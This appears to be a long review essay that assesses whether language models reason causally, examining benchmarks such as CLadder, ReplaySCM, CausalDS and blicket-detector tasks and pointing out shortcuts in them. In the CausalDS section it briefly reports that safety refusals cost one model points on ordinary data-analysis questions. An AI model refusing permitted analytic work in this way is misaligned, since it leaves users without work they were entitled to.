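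In the audit's ablations, Clarke and colleagues removed parts of the questions to see whether five frontier models still answered them correctly. They first removed the background statement and the description of the causal graph, separately and then together. Without the graph, the probabilities don't formally determine the answer. Yet the models' accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

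But a good reasoner can often fill in a missing graph. If we deleted the graph from the vaccination question, most readers would assume that vulnerability comes before vaccination, compare the death rates within each group and correctly answer no. Clarke and colleagues used the ordinary stories for these tests, so the models could have done the same. Deleting the graph from the nonsense stories would be a better test, because a reader can't guess the graph from their names.

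Changing the graph while keeping the numbers would be even more informative. In the drug example, where the symptom influences who gets the drug, treating everyone instead of no one lowers survival from 40% to 25%. Suppose the question said instead that the drug affects the symptom, which then affects survival, and that nothing else connects them. Survival calculated from the same records would then be 74% with the drug and 32% without it, so a model that used the graph would have to change its answer.

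Clarke and colleagues then made three versions of the test, one without the first probability, one without the second, and one without any probabilities. They expected accuracy to fall to 50%, because the remaining information was not enough to calculate the answer. Accuracy fell, but stayed 11 to 21 percentage points above that level.

On the first two versions, a model can score above 50% by using the information that remains. Suppose a question asks whether a treatment raises the chance of recovery, and only the rate with treatment remains, at 90%. The missing rate is probably lower, so yes is a sensible guess. If both rates were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, guessing this way would be right 75% of the time. In the vaccination question, the answer is still certain after the share of vulnerable people is deleted.

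Removing all the numbers is a fairer test, but some questions can be answered without them. The collider questions depend only on the graph, and another type asks which method to use. These two types make up 5% of the set, so a model that answered all of them correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 53%. Familiar stories can raise the score further, because a model can guess without any figures that smoking makes lung cancer more likely.

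The deletions therefore show that models answer partly from sources other than calculation when they can't calculate, but not that they do so when the numbers are there. Offering "not enough information" as a third answer would help settle whether they do, because a model that normally calculates should notice that numbers are missing.

Clarke and colleagues found a more worrying kind of fragility when they deleted one token at a time from questions about how common something is overall, and asked GPT-5.2 each version 100 times. The model always got one question right, but almost always got it wrong once they removed "hard" from "hard-working". It got a nearly identical question right only 8% of the time, but removing any of several unimportant tokens raised this to almost 100%. No sensible method of calculation depends on such details. However, these results appear to come from GPT-5.2 answering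 without reasoning. It scores 75% on questions of this type without reasoning and 99% with it, so with reasoning there can be few questions that it nearly always gets wrong.

### Do the models use the patterns that the forest found?

The forest's success shows that the questions contain shortcuts, but a language model need not use them. The forest also had an advantage, since it learned from thousands of questions with their official answers. If the language models relied on the same patterns, they should do well and badly on the same types of question as the forest. The audit's own results make it possible to check this:

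| | Random forest | GPT-5.5 without reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 97% | 96% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Effect on people who had the treatment | 99% | 82% | 89% | 89% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 57% | 94.5% | 59% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 49% | 70% | 94% | 89% |
| All ten types | 87% | 81% | 95% | 92% |

In deterministic counterfactual questions, such as the firing-squad story, the causes fully determine the outcome. The forest did no better than guessing on these questions, and a second forest, which used a numerical summary of the whole text, scored 52%. Both reasoning models were right about nine times out of ten. They may have used some pattern that neither forest could detect, but the shortcuts identified in the audit can't explain these scores.

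The collider questions support the same conclusion. They contain the simplest shortcut in the set, and a model that had learned CLadder's patterns from its training data should have found it. But GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored only 59%. On the questions it missed, it probably mistook the correlation among admitted students for an effect, which is a causal error.

GPT-5.5 scored 13 points higher overall with reasoning than without it, though the model and its training data were the same. This gain is easier to explain if the model was calculating, because calculation takes several steps, while applying a learned association between certain wording and the answer "no" takes little thought. But causal questions also involve ordinary arithmetic, so some of the gain may come from getting the sums right.

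On average treatment effects, however, the forest scored almost as high as the best models, so a high score there doesn't show whether a solver did a causal calculation or only compared two numbers. If nothing confounds the treatment and the outcome, comparing the outcome's probability with and without the treatment is the correct causal calculation. It is a shortcut only if the solver does it without checking the graph.

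### Chance scores on CounterBench

If models have learned to reason about causes, they should also do well on similar questions from another source. Clarke and colleagues tested this with CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Nine runs of commercial models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. The random forest scored 79.1%. They take the models' failure as a sign that their success on CLadder doesn't generalise.

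The forest's score is a problem for this argument. Clarke and colleagues attribute it to transfer, meaning that patterns learned from CLadder also worked on CounterBench. The four open models they had trained on CLadder improved on CounterBench too, from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. If the commercial models had learned the same patterns from CLadder data, they should have improved at least somewhat. Clarke and colleagues accept that the models don't seem to rely on the features that helped the forest. But this weakens their main explanation for the high CLadder scores, that the models had learned CLadder's patterns.

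It is also odd that a forest that did no better than chance on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals did so well on a set of only counterfactual questions, and the audit doesn't explain why.

The commercial models' scores are suspiciously alike. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are less than four points apart here, though they differ enormously on almost every other test. A model that gave the same answer to every question would score about 50% on a balanced set, so something in the set-up may have led all the models to do that. The prompt asked for a single word, which would hurt models that need to write out their reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 still scored 50.3% with reasoning on, when it reasons before giving its one-word answer. A fault in how the test recorded the answers would also produce such scores. Counts of each model's yes and no answers would help distinguish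 these possibilities, but the audit doesn't report them.

Models might also get CounterBench questions wrong by misreading its rules for answering. Suppose a model is told that blick causes dax and that blick happened, and is asked whether dax would have happened without blick. The expected answer is no, but that follows only if nothing else can cause dax. A model that didn't assume this would get some questions wrong. But the rule is the same for every question of that kind, so misreading it should produce a consistent pattern of errors, and it would be a coincidence if these always left the total score at 50%.

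In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5.5 scored 83.6% on CounterBench, and the other five frontier models scored between 76.7% and 85.7%. If those figures are right, current models can handle the questions and their rules, and the audit's chance scores come from how Clarke and colleagues ran the test. The two papers may have used different versions, since the audit labels its set "CounterBench Alpha". The higher figures also need checking, because they can't all be shares of the same 1,200 questions, the number in the audit. The researchers may have used another selection or left out some answers. Until someone runs the same questions with both prompts and publishes the models' replies, the audit's CounterBench result is poor evidence that models can't reason causally.

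Even a score of 80% on CounterBench would not show how well a model handles less tidy questions. *The Illusion of What If* introduces WhatIfBench, a test with 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if the United States had used female combat pilots in the Second World War. A language model breaks each answer into separate claims, and an AI judge checks whether the answer connects them and covers the points on a list. The same six models scored between 52 and 65 out of 100, and their ranking changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was first on CounterBench but fourth on WhatIfBench. The most common fault in the weaker answers was a missing link between a cause and its supposed effect.

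The judge looks for explicit causal links and doesn't check whether they are true, so these marks reflect how fully an answer spells out its reasoning. A prompt that led GPT-5.5 through causal steps raised its score by 2.6 points, so the low marks don't prove that the models lack the causal knowledge. But they do suggest that solving a puzzle whose variables and links are given is a different skill from deciding which variables and links matter.

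### Private generators and trained baselines

Clarke and colleagues suggest three ways to make computed puzzles more trustworthy. The first is to build a generator that produces only patterns that also hold in the real world. They think this is unlikely to succeed unless real systems produce the data.

Another option is to keep the generator and all its questions private, as the organisers of a competition for statistical methods of causal inference have done. A model then can't learn the generator's patterns in training. Some shortcuts would remain, because a model might still infer from a question itself that the first two numbers are enough. Privacy is also hard to maintain when testing commercial models, because the testers have to send the questions to the company that runs the model. They would need an agreement that the company won't train on the questions, or a new generator for each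 round of testing.

Where neither is practical, Clarke and colleagues recommend always comparing a language model with a simpler model trained on the public questions. This takes little effort, and it would have prevented researchers from treating 87% on CLadder as a sign of causal reasoning. The comparison is most useful when made separately for each type of question. Suppose one solver has GPT-5.5's success rates with reasoning, another has the forest's, and each question is independent of the others. The first solver is only 1.3 times as likely as the second to get ten questions about average treatment effects right, but about 700 times as likely to get ten deterministic counterfactuals right. Testers could also use the simple model to select the questions, keeping mainly those it gets wrong. They would then have to train a new simple model on the remaining questions, in case the selection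 had introduced a new pattern.

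## Can a model work out an unfamiliar mechanism from evidence it is given?

Language models can often work out much of an unfamiliar mechanism from evidence in the prompt. But in the most direct test so far, even the best model got a whole system right only about a third of the time. In these tests, researchers invent a small system, show a model how it behaved in some situations, and ask how it would behave in others. The model has to work out the rules before it can answer, whereas CLadder's questions give the causal graph and the probabilities, so the model only has to do the calculation.

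Recall helps much less here, because a program picks the rules at random and no text contains them. A variable with three possible causes, each on or off, can follow any of 2⁸ = 256 rules, and five such variables allow about a trillion combinations. The program may still leave shortcuts, as CLadder's generator did. A model may also have learned general methods for fitting rules to tables, but it has to apply them to evidence it has never seen.

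### Two rules that fit the same evidence

Suppose there are three lamps, A, B and C. B was on in every recorded round, and C was on exactly when A was. The rule "C copies A" fits this record, and so does "C is on only when A and B are both on". More rounds with B on would not separate the two rules, but turning B off while A is on would, because C would stay on under the first rule and go off under the second.

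Suppose the second rule is the true one. A model that saw only the record and answered "C copies A" has not reasoned badly, so it would be unfair to mark it wrong. Comparing formulas word for word would also be unfair, since "A and B" and "not (not A or not B)" are the same rule. A better method is to test the model's answer on interventions that were not in the evidence, and give full marks if it predicts the outcomes correctly. This is fair only if the evidence settles those outcomes. If it doesn't, as with the record of the two lamps earlier, the best reply is that the answer is still open.

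### ReplaySCM

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,300 problems that scores answers this way. Each problem has a hidden structural causal model with six to ten on-off variables. Three are roots, whose values come from outside the system. Every other variable follows a rule built from "not", "and", "or", "exclusive or" and "if and only if". In the main problems, the language model is given 8 to 11 tables of about a dozen rows each. In most tables, the problem generator forces some variables to particular values, and the table shows which ones. The language model must write a rule for every variable that isn't a root, and it can't run code.

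A program then tests the answer on the tables in the prompt and on eight new ones with different interventions. In each row, it keeps the forced variables at their assigned values, copies the root variables from the table and calculates the rest from the submitted rules. On the strictest score, an answer counts only if every calculated value in every table is right.

One version of the test gives the causal order of the variables, so that the model knows which could affect which, and another hides it:

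| | Order given: fits the evidence | Order given: also right in all new tables | Order hidden: fits the evidence | Order hidden: also right in all new tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 34% | 63% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 29% | 42% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 26% | 18% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36% | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Search program | 98% | 60% | 90% | 54% |

The search program looks for formulas that fit all the evidence. It almost always finds some, but about 40% of its fitting answers are wrong in at least one new table. These wrong answers fit the evidence as well as the true rules do, so underdetermination explains the errors. It also explains many of the language models' errors. With the order given, 56% of GPT-5.4's fitting answers were right in all the new tables, close to the search program's 61%. GPT-5.4's main difficulty was finding rules that fit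 the evidence.

Batzoglou checked this by adding evidence to 100 of the problems until it ruled out every rival answer that the search programs or the language models had found. Every language-model answer that fitted the evidence was then also right in all the new tables. The models still did worse when the order was hidden.

The task is close to ordinary rule-fitting when the order is given, but when it is hidden the model also has to work out which way causation runs, mainly from the interventions. On 100 problems that appeared in both versions, hiding the order cut the share of Claude Opus 4.6's answers that fitted the evidence from 58% to 28%. GPT-5.4's share was 58% with the order and 62% without it, so working out the direction does not seem to have been its main difficulty. When the prompt also hid which variables were roots, GPT-5.4's answers fitted the evidence in only 8% of problems,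 and no language model was completely right in more than 5%, compared with 56% for the search program.

The all-or-nothing score leaves out a good deal of partial success. With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 found exactly the right causes for 74% of variables, but for every variable in only 28% of problems. If a problem has five rules and each has an independent 74% chance of being right, all five will be right only 22% of the time. When GPT-5.4 did find all the right causes, its rules fitted the evidence 96% of the time.

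In another task, Batzoglou gave language models a causal model that fitted the evidence and asked them to find a different one that also fitted, along with an intervention that would distinguish the two. This is a larger version of the lamp problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 95% of the problems with hidden order, though it had fitted the evidence from scratch on only 11% of them. So a language model can show that the evidence fits more than one causal model and identify an intervention that would distinguish them, at least when it is given one candidate and a small change to that candidate produces another.

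These worlds are small and free of noise, and the tables show every variable, so there are no hidden confounders. Success would therefore be weak evidence that a model could work out causes from a hospital's records. The low scores are also a poor measure of current ability, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and the four models in the table ran at medium reasoning effort.

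### Grid puzzles and program code

CausalARC uses grids of cells instead of tables. Each puzzle is built on a structural causal model, written in Python, that turns an input grid into an output grid. To make a counterfactual example, the program changes part of the grid and recomputes the output with the same background values. In *Stress-Testing Reasoning with Causal World Models*, Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli gave language models a few examples of each puzzle and asked them to predict the output after a change, write a program that reproduces the transformation, or identify the logical rules that connect the cells.

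No model was best at all three tasks. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly perfect on the logical rules. Grok 4 was better at predicting grids than at writing programs, while o4-mini was better at writing programs. A single causal model of a puzzle should support both, so the difference is slight evidence that these models don't form one, although writing correct Python is also a separate skill. The test is too small for firm conclusions, with six puzzles for counterfactuals, four for programs and three for logic, each presented in ten prompts. When the prompt included counterfactual examples, 11 of 17 models did at least as well on the counterfactual task, but that count includes ties and could easily be chance.

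Program code allows a more exact test of rung 3. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many supposedly counterfactual questions state all the background conditions, so a model can skip abduction, the step of inferring those conditions from what happened. To prevent this, they hide a number inside a short program. In one program, the hidden number r is between 2 and 8. If the input x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose the program returned −4 for x = 10. What would it have returned for x = 20? The output shows that r was 6, so the answer is 120. Revealing r would turn this into a rung-2 question.

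They also make some questions ambiguous by having the program return only a remainder. If the program above divided its result by 3 and returned the remainder, the run with x = 10 would have given 2, and r could have been 3 or 6. The output for x = 20 would then have been 2 or 0, and a complete answer would have to include both. This handles underdetermination well because it rewards a model for reporting exactly the answers the evidence allows.

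Accuracy dropped by 25% to 40% for models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet when r was hidden. The hidden version also takes more calculation and may have several answers to find, so trouble with counterfactuals doesn't explain the whole drop. On the simplest programs, o4-mini gave exactly the right set of answers 76% of the time, but scored 91% with partial credit for incomplete sets. Vashishtha and colleagues list trying every possible value of r as a typical failure. But when r can only be a whole number from 2 to 8, trying each value and keeping those that reproduce the output is a correct way to do abduction.

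Their training experiment is more informative. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions raised its score on simple programs from 14% to 59%, but its score on programs with a kind of loop missing from the training examples fell from 3.3% to 2.1%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the same model only for correct final answers, raised the two scores to 68% and 8%. It also improved the model's answers to word problems with a hidden quantity, such as an unknown service fee, although the training used only code. Imitation seems to have taught the model what solutions to one type of program look like, while reinforcement learning apparently taught it a procedure it could partly reuse, though 8% is still very low.

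### Do answers about the parts agree with the whole?

Testers can also check a model's answers against each other. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) uses a story about a party where guests are happy if they get enough candies or if certain other guests are happy. The prompt states these invented rules, so the model only has to combine them. The researchers asked many yes-or-no questions, such as whether Celine would be happy if Xinyu were happy regardless of the candies. From the answers, they estimated for each pair of guests the probability that the second would be happy if the first were happy, and unhappy if the first were not.

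Xinyu can affect Yasmin only through Celine, so the probability for Xinyu and Yasmin must equal the probability for Xinyu and Celine times the probability for Celine and Yasmin. If those two are 0.5 and 0.4, the probability for Xinyu and Yasmin must be 0.2. Someone will satisfy this equation if they answer every question from one causal model of the party, but may not if they use a separate rule of thumb for each question.

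Of the seven models, only o1 was right about both the parts and the whole. GPT-4o did well on the parts when given worked examples. The product of these estimates was within 10% of the true value more than 95% of the time, but its direct estimate of the whole, for Xinyu and Yasmin, was never that close. Maasch and colleagues compare GPT-4o to a student who passes a quiz by memorising and doesn't notice when two questions are equivalent. Their examples suggest another explanation, because GPT-4o sometimes followed a chain of guests partway and ignored the rest, which would produce the same inconsistency even if the model represented every rule correctly.

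Consistent answers can also be wrong. A model that put every probability at 1 would be consistent, since 1 × 1 = 1. The researchers call success on such tasks "necessary but not sufficient" for showing that a model can reason, and they used only one story and models that are now old. The method is still useful because testers can check for consistency even when nobody knows the right answers.

### When familiar names or stories get in the way

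Prior expectations about a subject may also keep models from using the evidence they are given. *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) includes a story in which a stressful job causes lack of sleep, which makes a woman happier, which sharpens her thinking. When asked what caused what in such stories, GPT-4o tended to give the answer that is usually true instead of the one in the story. It also tended to treat whatever a story mentioned first as the cause. The stories were clear enough for three graduate students to recover the right order of causes in over 98% of a sample.

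GPT-4o did much better when the researchers had it write out the whole causal graph and then used a program to read the answers off it. When they gave the graph back to GPT-4o with the story and asked it to answer, the improvement disappeared for stories told in reverse order. GPT-4o had extracted the right structure but failed to use it. This is an old model, but the result shows that a wrong answer doesn't prove a model failed to work out the mechanism.

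Akiba (2026), in *The Illusion of Causality in LLMs*, draws on research into how children learn about causes to propose a standard for such tests. By this standard, genuine causal understanding must work in unfamiliar settings and must rely on conditional structure (how variables are related once others are held fixed) rather than on familiar words. For example, children with bigger feet read better on average, but the link largely disappears among children of the same age. A learner sensitive to conditional structure will not conclude that big feet help with reading, even if the variables have names like "X7" and "X9".

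In a pilot study, Akiba gave one language model the same numbers labelled with meaningful names and with codes. The model reliably chose the right causal structure when the names were meaningful, but with codes it often chose the wrong one or changed its answer, mostly where the overall correlation was misleading. Meaningful names helped the model here, but in Du and colleagues' similarly designed test with the drink brands, the names misled the models.

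The same numbers often fit several causal graphs, so a model's failure on variables with coded names counts against it only if the numbers allow just one answer. The standard is a good one if it includes that condition, because unfamiliar names prevent recall and misleading correlations make the simplest shortcut fail. ReplaySCM comes close to meeting it, since its variables have names like X1 and its rules depend on combinations of variables. But a general method for fitting rules could also pass such a test, so a pass would not show what kind of system produced the answers.

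### CausalDS: estimating effects from imperfect data

Real analysts usually have some background knowledge and a messy dataset. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) imitates this situation with generated data. For each scene, a program samples a structural causal model, and a language model writes a story that fits its graph. The agent being tested receives the story and a table of data, and it can write and run code. In many scenes, the table replaces an important variable with several noisy measurements of it, and only a small part of the table also includes the true values. The questions cover all three rungs of Pearl's ladder, and the correct response is to abstain when the graph and data can't determine an answer.

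In one scene, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation. Irrigation increases soil erosion, but the soil's permeability, which nobody measured, affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion. Statisticians call the subsidy an instrument because it affects erosion only through irrigation. We can use an instrument to find the average effect of irrigation if we add an assumption, such as that irrigation adds the same amount of erosion on every field. The causal graph alone doesn't justify that assumption.

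Twelve agents took a realistic exam of 100 tasks and a hard exam of 200, three times each. The pass rates below cover questions that have one right answer or call for abstention. The errors are the median for numerical answers, roughly as a fraction of the size of the quantity:

| | Realistic: pass rate | Realistic: error | Hard: pass rate | Hard: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 0.084 | 90.4% | 0.155 |
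| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 0.103 | 85.4% | 0.125 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 0.080 | 73.0% | 0.121 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 0.140 | 64.5% | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 0.223 | 69.0% | 0.437 |

Safety refusals lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score on the realistic exam, because unanswered questions counted as failures. For the hard exam, the researchers left out scenes that had triggered a refusal.

All the agents could read the causal graph off the story almost perfectly, but they differed in whether they recognised which effects the graph allows one to determine. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be determined when the graph didn't support this, usually because there was an instrument. Leban and colleagues report that models which answered nearly every answerable question correctly abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. On the realistic exam,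 GPT-6 Astra failed only one or two of the 34 questions behind its pass rate in each run. Those 34 include answerable questions, so it missed at most two unanswerable ones per run.

Every agent was overconfident about its estimates. The ranges they gave were supposed to contain the true effect 95% of the time, but missed it too often. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the range was too narrow. Overconfidence was GPT-6 Astra's main weakness on the hard exam, where it came fourth overall despite having the best pass rate.

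In CausalDS the story supplies the graph, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can use a stated structure to analyse data, while ReplaySCM tests whether it can find the structure. The CausalDS stories are about realistic subjects, so prior knowledge could help somewhat. CausalDS checked for this by changing the stories and variable names while keeping the underlying scenes the same, and the results stayed stable.

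### What does a pass show if the model writes code?

ReplaySCM's search program did better than every language model in the test, though its only causal knowledge is what its programmer built in. A language model that could run code might write a similar program and match that score. The rules the new program found would form a causal model of the small world, since anyone could use them to answer questions on all three rungs. But that causal model would be in a file, and the score would not show whether the language model's network also represented it.

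Writing the program would still be evidence of more general causal knowledge. For instance, when looking for a variable's rule, the writer has to know to ignore rows in which the tester forced that variable, because the rule did not apply in those rows, so they carry no information about it.

An agent that adjusts for a confounder or uses an instrument also shows some causal knowledge. But if the same method suits every question in a test, a model can pass by applying it automatically, which is a local rule that doesn't require a causal model. Questions that look suitable for the method but violate its conditions are more informative. CausalDS includes such questions, which provide an instrument but can't be answered. GPT-6 Astra's high pass rates on questions with instruments are some evidence that it checks whether a method applies, although they also count answerable questions. They are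 weaker evidence of a causal world model, because a model could have learned the rule "an instrument alone does not determine the average effect" from a textbook.

In a further test, researchers would change one mechanism after the agent has finished its analysis. Suppose the farmers' subsidy now also pays for planting trees, which reduce erosion. The subsidy is then no longer a valid instrument, but irrigation still harms the soil as much as before. An agent that understands the system should withdraw any estimate that relied on the instrument and keep its conclusions about how irrigation affects soil. Researchers could run this test with and without code to see how much the agent's understanding depends on it. They could also let the agent choose which fields to irrigate, instead of giving it evidence that someone else selected.

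## Do well-chosen experiments and successful actions show a causal model?

Choosing experiments well and acting successfully can be better evidence of a causal model than answering ready-made questions correctly, but a system can often do both with a fixed routine or by trial and error. In ReplaySCM, the tester decided which variables to force. In an interactive test, an agent (here, a language model that can act through software or a robot) makes that choice and has to work out which intervention would distinguish between its hypotheses. With the three lamps, for example, it has to recognize that turning B off while A is on would show which rule C follows, whereas turning A off would not, because C goes off under both rules.

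Agents that work with business software face the same problem. Song and Cai (2026) point out in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* that a log may show that payment comes before shipment without showing why. Payment may authorise the shipment, it may act through the inventory system, or a hidden trigger may set off both. If an agent blocks a payment and the parcel ships anyway, it learns that the shipment did not require the payment, which no number of ordinary logs would reveal.

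Two switches have only four combinations, so an agent that tries all four will find the rule for lamp C without considering any hypotheses. Well-chosen experiments are evidence of a causal model only if trying every combination is impractical and no simple routine does as well.

### Blicket machines

Developmental psychologists study how children experiment with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Under a disjunctive rule, any one blicket is enough, while under a conjunctive rule, all the blickets must be on the machine together. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children explored such machines freely and performed about 12 actions on average under either rule. An early version for language models, in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*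 (2022), left out the exploration. The prompt contained a description of what had happened when someone put objects on several machines, and a question about which of those machines a new one resembled.

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), the agent chooses one object to place or remove each turn and sees whether the machine is active. At the end, it names the blickets and the type of rule. With the standard rules, every agent was right in every run.

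A perfect score here is weak evidence of a causal model, because a fixed routine that requires no hypothesis until the end also achieves it. An agent following the routine first puts each object on the machine alone. If any objects light it, those are the blickets. If none does, the agent puts all the objects on and takes each one off in turn, putting it back before removing the next. The blickets are then the objects whose removal turns the machine off. With five objects, this takes at most ten tests and distinguishes all 57 machines that the two rules allow.

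The benchmark also has harder conditions with five objects and a limit of 75 steps. Five objects form only 32 combinations, and an agent that changes one object at a time can go through all of them in 31 moves, although the benchmark's designers describe 75 steps as too few to try every combination. The limit forces an agent to choose carefully only if the machine depends on something besides which objects are on it, such as their order.

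A rule that the agent doesn't expect would be a stricter test. Suppose the machine lights up when exactly one of A and B is on it. The routine would find that each lights the machine on its own, report a disjunctive rule and stop. An agent that treated the disjunctive rule as a hypothesis might also try A and B together and find that the rule was wrong.

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures whether models look for evidence against their own guesses. The model repeatedly chooses a set of objects to test, and each guess must name both the blickets and the rule. The researchers compare the number of tests that were incompatible with the model's hypothesis with the number that were compatible. A model that believes A and B are both necessary, and tests only sets containing both, will see the machine light up every time even if A alone is enough.

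The ratio can mislead, though. If a model believes that either A or B is enough, putting A on alone is a good way to refute that belief, but the test would presumably count as compatible because it fits the hypothesis. It would be better to score each test by how much it is expected to narrow down the possibilities.

### A hidden machine and two kinds of question

Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, gave agents a larger space to explore. The hidden object is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states in which the current state and the input symbol determine the next state. The machine accepts a sequence of symbols if the sequence leaves it in one of certain states. For example, a lamp with a push button that starts off is a two-state automaton that accepts any odd number of presses, because they leave the lamp on. The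 agent can ask whether the machine accepts a particular sequence (a membership query) or whether a proposed automaton is the right one (an equivalence query).

Computer scientists have had good methods for this since 1987, when Dana Angluin published an algorithm called L*. It assumes that two sequences lead to the same state until it finds a continuation that the machine accepts after one but not the other. It proposes an automaton built from the states it has told apart. If the automaton is wrong, the reply includes a sequence on which the automaton fails, which reveals a state the algorithm had missed. According to *L*LM* (2024), the number of membership queries grows only polynomially and the number of equivalence queries only linearly.

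The language models did much worse than the classic algorithms. Their performance dropped sharply as the number of states grew, though reasoning models were clearly stronger than the others. Menaged and colleagues examined the models' query records and found repeated failures in how the models planned queries, combined evidence and constructed hypotheses.

A correct automaton is good evidence that the agent has found the mechanism. An automaton with five states and two input symbols can be wired in about 300 million ways, so guessing won't work. The right one predicts the result of every sequence, including those the agent never tried. Because nothing in the machine is random, it also shows what would have happened if the agent had pressed a different button. As in ReplaySCM, however, the causal model is in the agent's written answer and may not be in the network.

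Failures are harder to interpret, because an agent that chooses its queries well but loses track of an earlier reply will propose the wrong machine. Researchers could locate the fault by letting L* choose the queries while the language model draws the automaton, and then swapping the roles. Equivalence queries also give the agent help that scientists don't get, since nobody can tell a scientist whether a theory is completely right. *L*LM* notes that such queries are often impossible in practice and people approximate them, for example by testing random sequences.

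### Who chooses the intervention?

In some systems that seem to experiment, an ordinary program does the choosing. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, combined a language model with an external Bayesian loop to answer Corr2Cause questions, which ask what follows about causes from a list of correlations. The work is divided as follows:

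| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Propose candidate causal graphs | Language model |
| Choose the question that should best separate the candidates | External program |
| Answer whether one variable would change if someone set another | Language model |
| Update the probability of each candidate | External program |
| Pick the most probable graph | External program |

The program encodes what each graph implies about interventions and calculates which yes-or-no question would reduce uncertainty most. So a well-chosen question is evidence of the programmer's knowledge of causal inference, not the language model's.

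The method also uses the language model's opinion in place of the result of an experiment, which is never run. Suppose the correlations fit both a chain (A causes B, which causes C) and a fork (B causes both A and C). Setting A would change C in the chain but not in the fork, so the correlations alone can't show whether it would change C. The proof that the method finds the right graph assumes that the language model answers correctly more than half the time. When the correlations don't settle the direction of causation, this assumption supplies the rung-2 information they lack.

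The method can't be as fast as the paper claims. With eight candidate graphs and answers that are 99% reliable, the paper's formula implies that one question identifies the true graph with a probability of at least 92%. But a single yes-or-no answer can't pick one graph out of eight. That takes at least three questions, even if every answer is correct.

Roy and Parbhoo report that their method matches specially trained models on Corr2Cause and beats them by an average of 24% on a new test with 7 to 24 variables. The correct answer to all 18,000 questions in the new test is negative, so a program that rejected every claim would get full marks. The result on the new test is therefore not evidence that either the language model or the whole system can discover causes.

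### An AI that chooses research experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a benchmark in which a language model chooses real experiments to run. It sets eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the results. The Researcher has 40 hours of processor time to reach the best score it can.

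For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and only the best attempt at each problem counted. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

Each experiment is an intervention on a training procedure, so choosing experiments efficiently requires some knowledge of what changes do. That knowledge could be many local rules learned from papers, such as that a certain adjustment usually makes training more stable. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model compare 540 final submissions with the literature. All of them tuned a known recipe, combined known parts or modified a known part, and none contained an entirely new part. The human experts'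 submissions fell into the same three groups, so the lack of invention doesn't distinguish models from people. But it does mean a solver could succeed without discovering a mechanism nobody had described.

In a more direct test of causal knowledge, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. Each model saw a description of the experiment, along with the experiments that came before it and their scores. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and actual scores, divided by the average change between consecutive scores up to that point in the run. Always predicting no change gave an error of 0.61. Because training and scoring vary by chance, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half the gap between those two figures, which puts their error near 0.41.

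So the models can partly predict the effects of an untried change. Some of this success may come from extending the trend in the earlier scores. Repeating the test without the description of the new experiment would show how much.

The transcripts also show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, and without repeats it is hard to tell an effect from luck. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation.

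Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06, though with so few problems neither drop is statistically significant. We would expect a drop both from a system that tries changes and keeps whatever raises the score, and from a researcher who understood the mechanisms perfectly but didn't know exactly what to improve. The forecasts are therefore better evidence about causal knowledge than the multiplier is.

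### Acting without predicting

*Acting Without Knowing* (December 2026) compares success and prediction on the same tasks. Multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, had to solve physics puzzles by placing a tool in a virtual scene, and could revise the placement after watching what happened. They also had to predict the consequences of their own placements and of new ones. The models sometimes solved the puzzles, but often mispredicted what their successful actions would do. Their predictions for new actions were less consistent than people's.

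With feedback, a model can solve a puzzle without being able to predict what any placement would do. If a blind placement solved the puzzle one time in five, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 89% of the time. A model that used the result of each attempt to improve the next could do better still.

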